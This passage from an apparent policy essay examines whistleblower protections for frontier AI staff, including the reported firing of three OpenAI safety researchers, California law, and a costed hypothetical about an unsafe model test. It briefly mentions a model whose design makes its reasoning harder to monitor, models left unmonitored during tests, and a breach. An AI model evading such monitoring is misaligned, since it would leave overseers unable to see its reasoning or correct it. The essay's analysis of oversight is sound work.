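British unions have also gained easier access to technology workers. Since October 30, 2026, they have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing risk fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a third union, Prospect, has agreed on access to Google's more than 7,000 UK staff, after a similar deal with Meta covering about 5,000. Meta employees have separately organized through the CWU's technology branch against a program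 that collects data from staff. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* describes hundreds of sign-ups and one small concession, which lets employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time.

No frontier AI company appears to have recognized a union for its US researchers. Google employees there can join the Alphabet Workers Union, which has urged them to organize in case Google gives in to the Pentagon's demands over AI. But Google has no duty to bargain with the union for staff who have not chosen it as their representative through the Board's process. Only 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some staff at Anthropic are interested in organizing, partly because they worry about corporate governance that would centralize power. This account is secondhand,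 and no public campaign at Anthropic has followed.

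## How the mechanisms would work for frontier AI staff

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers at US frontier AI companies have no recognized union to represent them if their employer accuses them of misconduct. Three OpenAI safety employees needed that kind of help this fall. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager.

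CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not publicly described any specific violation. ABC News reported that OpenAI also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

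The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each of them says the company gave a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.
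- Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

On October 8 the fired safety researchers published a four-page joint letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported. They denied leaking concerns about a new model, Astra, to the news site The Information. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

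OpenAI's investigation is the most unusual part of the case. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes the Journal's later reporting. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It had reportedly begun looking for a leak after an article about Astra, a model whose design improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see.

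California law generally forbids employers from asking to see employees' personal messages, with an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI could probably rely on that exception if it had good grounds to suspect these three people. Employees can refuse to unlock a phone, but if the exception applies, the company may dismiss them for refusing.

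#### What the facts say about motive

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, citing its information rules, but they disagree about whether anyone broke those rules. OpenAI has released no evidence that would settle the question.

The company's motive can only be inferred. The three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). The three different reasons would fit a leak investigation used to remove critics, but they would also fit an honest one that started with one leak and uncovered separate problems on three people's phones and accounts.

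OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also written a memo about the company's security. By his account, quoted in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, OpenAI told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". If he is right, the information rules gave the company a reason to discipline him, and his criticism led it to fire him instead of warning him. That would be very hard to prove in court, because he may really have broken the rules.

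The law probably would not treat the three as whistleblowers, even on the most favorable reading. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He said there probably shouldn't be one, but he reserved judgment on whether the firings were right.

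#### The letter from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13.

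No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December, nor any lawsuit or settlement involving the three researchers.

In August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, and both companies answered. Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he requested (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). In the October letter, the lawmakers added that OpenAI's answer had left out an important warning from its own employees. According to The New York Times, which the lawmakers relied on, two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

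Members of the minority party can't compel a company to answer such a letter. In 1986, members of Congress had more success with Morton Thiokol, which depended on NASA contracts, whereas OpenAI gets most of its revenue from private customers. Once Democrats take the majority in January, committee chairs could subpoena answers to some of these questions.

### What differs from the older cases

An engineer at BART or General Electric would recognize much of this story, but several features of AI work change which mechanisms would help.

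Companies limit who can see a model's design or an unreleased test result, so a detailed warning can point to a handful of people even if nobody signs it. For a team of five, the chance that the company identifies the employee (q in the earlier formula) could be far above the assumed 50%.

The GE engineers gave up their salaries, but a frontier AI researcher may also have millions of dollars in equity at stake. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). No legal defense fund could replace that much money. But researchers in such demand might find new work faster than the engineers did, as long as other companies don't see them as a risk.

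Companies can closely monitor work accounts and devices, and the OpenAI case suggests that personal phones aren't safe for coordinating either. Disappearing messages erase what was said, but they can look suspicious to an investigator, and they also delete evidence that might have cleared the employee. Courts can penalize people for deleting messages after a lawsuit has become likely. An employee can, however, refuse to show privileged messages to a lawyer.

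Some researchers depend on their employer for permission to live in the United States. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled employees, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A fund can pay for an immigration lawyer, but it can't extend the deadline. These employees might need a job offer from another company before speaking out, and asking for one could reveal their plan.

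Many AI dangers also break no law, and no US regulator has clear authority to stop a dangerous model. The nuclear engineers could at least take their concerns to a federal agency that licensed reactors.

An AI employee can't always publish the evidence. The University of California could put Brown & Williamson's documents online without making cigarettes more dangerous, but a description of how a model evades its safeguards might help other people misuse it. Publishing a model's design could also be trade secret theft. An AI whistleblower therefore often needs a recipient who can understand the evidence and keep it secret.

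AI employees with relevant information, at least those at OpenAI and Anthropic, have better prospects this fall than they would have had a year ago because they can take it to officials who are already investigating their companies. The tobacco scientists became much safer once officials had opened inquiries and wanted their testimony. Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

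### Five researchers and an unsafe test

Suppose five researchers at a large frontier AI company in California learn on Monday that the company will test a new model's hacking skills on Friday. The test computers will be connected to the internet, although the company promised in its published safety framework to isolate models during such tests. Two of the five are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The other three build testing tools, and one of them has a work visa. The five have discussed the problem in person and agree that the test is unsafe.

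This is close to what the two OpenAI employees reportedly warned about before the Hugging Face breach. The five have several ways to act, and their protection would depend heavily on the promise in the safety framework.

| Route | If the test breaks the published promise | If it breaks no law | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting a lawyer | Confidential | Confidential, but trade-secret immunity may not apply | Doesn't stop the test |
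| Reporting to the state | Protects all five | Protects at most the two safety staff | The state may act too slowly |
| Escrow deposit | Uncertain, better if lawyers hold the deposit | Weaker | May never match |
| Open letter | Little or no protection | Little or no protection | Identifies everyone |
| Talking to an outside evaluator | No protection unless the company authorized it | Same | Can lead to dismissal |

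A lawyer's consultation would cost five people $7,200 each at the rates in the earlier example of ten colleagues. Psst or another nonprofit might advise them for free. The lawyer can compare the test plan with the safety framework and tell the group which documents to leave alone. If the two safety staff approved the plan before they understood the problem, they may need a separate lawyer.

The safest way for the five to get an outsider's view of whether the test is dangerous is probably to have the lawyer bring in a technical expert under the privilege. They should still check that the expert doesn't work for a competitor or for an evaluator that has a contract with their employer.

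Under California's SB 53, the company may break the law if it departs from its published framework. All five could report this to the attorney general. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would protect them, including through a presumption of retaliation if the company dismisses them within 90 days.

The company could rebut that presumption by showing that it dismissed the employee for another reason. Wang, for example, says her employer used her access to one mailbox as a reason to dismiss her, though she no longer wanted that access. The five should therefore avoid opening files they don't need, even to strengthen their evidence, and should ask the company in writing to remove any access they no longer use.

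If the framework made no promise about internet access, the three who build tools would probably lose their protection. The two safety staff could still report a catastrophic risk, but only if they had reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale that SB 53 requires. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. In their report, the two could tell the attorney general whom else to question, if the others consented. If the state then subpoenaed the other three, they would be answering an official demand instead of volunteering information.

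Speed is the main problem. The attorney general's office would have four days to understand the report and persuade the company to delay, and the office has no clear power to block a test. A manager could postpone the test in an hour. The five could report to the company and the state on the same day, since section 1102.5 covers both. Reporting to the company would reveal who they are, but with only five people involved, the company would probably work this out anyway.

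**An escrow deposit.** If each of the five independently had a 20% chance of making a deposit, an escrow that required two deposits would have a 26% chance of getting them, and one that required three would have a 6% chance. The five have already found each other, so they gain little from an intermediary that introduces them. An escrow would be more useful if each had noticed a different fault in the test and didn't know that the others were worried. It would also suit a danger that builds over months much better than a test on Friday.

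**An open letter.** Signing a letter would identify all five. If each paid $7,200 for legal advice and had the same losses at stake as the employee in the base case, the expected cost would stay under $200,000 only if the chance of retaliation were below about 8%. A group of five is unlikely to bring the risk that low. OpenAI dismissed three people at once in October, when it was already under scrutiny for its safety failures.

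The signers couldn't describe the test in the letter without revealing confidential information, but if they left it out, the public would learn only that five people are worried. They could ask for more time to test models safely, which would give them a better argument under labor law. They could also make the letter conditional and invite the whole research staff to sign, but they probably couldn't collect enough signatures by Friday.

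**A conversation with an outside evaluator.** An evaluator such as METR would understand the danger faster than most officials. But as Bullock pointed out, no law appears to protect the conversation. The employee's position is different if the company has hired the evaluator and made one of the five the evaluator's contact, because the company has authorized at least some of what that person says. Korbak says he had that role. A contact should get the limits of the job in writing, including which facts they may share, through which channels, and who can approve an exception.

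On these facts, the five would do best to see a lawyer together on Monday or Tuesday, then report to a manager and the attorney general at the same time. If the attorney general's office needs technical help, it can ask an evaluator, so the information would reach an expert through a protected route.

### Which savings matter most

The same comparison can be made in money by returning to the employee who faces an expected cost of $632,500:

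- A fund that pays all legal fees and defense costs (F and D) saves $57,500, or 9%.
- Halving the chance of identification (q) saves $306,250, or 48%.
- Fully protecting the employee's equity (E) saves $500,000, or 79%.

Only the last brings the cost below the $200,000 that this employee would accept. Secrecy alone would reach that level only if q fell from 50% to about 15%, which is unrealistic for somebody on a small team.

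The ranking depends on the inputs, so the table varies them one at a time. Each percentage is the share of the expected cost that a measure removes.

| Employee | Expected cost | Paying F and D | Halving q | Protecting equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | $632,500 | 9% | 48% | 79% |
| No equity | $132,500 | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| $500,000 in equity | $257,500 | 22% | 46% | 49% |
| $10 million in equity | $2,632,500 | 2% | 50% | 95% |
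| 90% chance of identification | $1,122,500 | 8% | 49% | 80% |
| 16% chance of retaliation | $216,000 | 15% | 45% | 74% |

Protecting equity saves more than halving q does whenever the equity is worth more than lost income, damages and defense costs combined, which total $450,000 here. This holds whatever the chances of identification and retaliation. Many senior researchers at frontier AI companies would have more equity than that. Contractors and new hires might have less, and a legal defense fund would do much more for them.

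A company that never intended to cancel anyone's vested equity can also protect it at almost no cost by giving up the power to cancel it, whereas a fund has to raise $57,500 from donors to save the employee $57,500. A binding promise would protect employees better than OpenAI's 2024 memo, because they could enforce the promise in court.

But a dismissed employee would still lose unvested equity, even if the company promised not to take back vested equity. If half of the $2 million had not yet vested, the promise would save $250,000 instead of $500,000, and the expected cost would be $382,500. Protecting the unvested shares would require a court order or settlement that restores them, or a contract that speeds up vesting if the company dismisses someone after a protected disclosure.

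The formula also treats the measures as separate, although they depend on one another. An employee without a lawyer may be unable to enforce a promise about equity, so the 9% understates what a legal defense fund contributes. The formula also leaves out some harms, including the loss of a visa, a criminal charge for revealing trade secrets, and the strain on a family. For a researcher who might have to leave the country within 60 days, these could matter more than anything in the table.

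It also leaves out the value of the warning. Someone who believes a test could cause a disaster may accept a much higher cost than $200,000, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he put nearly $2 million at risk.

### What the companies have promised

Companies could reduce several of these burdens themselves. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that, after the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. The three researchers addressed their letter to that committee, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them. California now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel.

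A published whistleblowing policy is more useful than a hotline alone, because outsiders can check whether the company followed it and an employee's lawyer can cite it. OpenAI accuses the three of handling information "outside established company procedures", but the public can't tell what rules those procedures set for conversations with evaluators. A good policy would list the outside organizations employees may talk to, the subjects they may discuss, and the circumstances in which the company may ask to inspect a personal phone. It would also require the company to give written reasons if it dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern.

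#### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and other AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force has since set a December 31 deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors.

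An auditor inside the company would give employees someone qualified to hear their concerns. But an employee can't sue over a promise that is only morally binding, and the US whistleblower laws discussed earlier don't list private auditors as protected recipients. A company could fix this by writing into the auditor's contract that any employee may speak to the auditor in private without fear of retaliation. If it put the same promise in its published safety framework, breaking it might also become a violation that employees could report under SB 53.

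Companies have slowly been giving outside evaluators access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days of access after the Hugging Face breach, which critics said was too little. In September Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and assess its models. That month Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

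Koch and his co-authors, who include people who support AI whistleblowers, think OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. The evidence doesn't establish a contradiction, because a company can consistently welcome evaluators through an official channel and forbid private chats with them. But the boundary was hard for employees to see, because Greenblatt worked at Redwood at the time of the Signal chats, and Redwood was one of the two groups that OpenAI had invited in. It is not known whether those chats had anything to do with Redwood's official work.

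### Pressure from inside

Staff at OpenAI have sometimes changed the company's course without a hotline, a union or a public letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute over the company's role in politics. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about it for employees. International Business Times, summarizing an Axios report, says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned plans for an additional $25 million, and presents this as evidence of researchers' growing influence over corporate political strategy.

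Semafor published Lovely's article on October 2, one day after news of the three dismissals. Both outcomes came from the same company within a few months of each other. The whole staff could know about the political plans and object to them together, and executives could give way without revealing a secret or delaying a product. By contrast, a dispute over how the company tests one model involves fewer people, who may not be allowed to explain the problem to their colleagues.

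Much of this power comes from the scarcity of researchers, because a company that loses several of them to a competitor may fall behind. People the company is less eager to keep, such as program managers or contractors, have less bargaining power when they raise the same concern, and would benefit from having prominent researchers speak first.

Internal pressure also leaves a record on the company's systems. Lovely learned what employees thought from their Slack messages, and an employer could read the same messages.

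### The case for strict confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a foreign government might steal it. Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. After an accusation like that, a security team will understandably take encrypted chats with an outsider seriously.

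A leak can do harm even when the employee means well. A safety researcher who receives design details may store them on an insecure laptop, discuss them with friends or later join a competitor. The company can't check what was shared if the messages delete themselves. If every employee could decide which secrets to share for the sake of safety, the company would have no way to tell a whistleblower from a spy who claimed to be one. This may be part of why Bullock thinks the law shouldn't protect such disclosures.

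The best reply is that an employee can warn a restricted recipient while revealing much less than a competitor would want. An evaluator or official can often judge a danger from whether a test took place, whether anyone was monitoring it and what the model did. They don't need the model's weights. Balesni says in the joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI might still object that he was not the right person to decide which details were sensitive, but agreeing on a list of such details in advance would settle that.

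Astra is a harder case because its secret design is part of the danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor, and an outsider can't judge how much harder without learning something about the design that causes the problem. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company whether it had assessed how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", two features of that design, would affect oversight of its agents. An employee who knows the answer could harm OpenAI by publishing it, but would do much less harm by giving it in confidence to someone with the authority to ask.

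For most such questions, no U.S. official yet has both the technical knowledge to evaluate the answer and the power to act on it. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Until one passes, an employee may have to choose between telling an official who can keep the information secret and telling an evaluator who can understand it.
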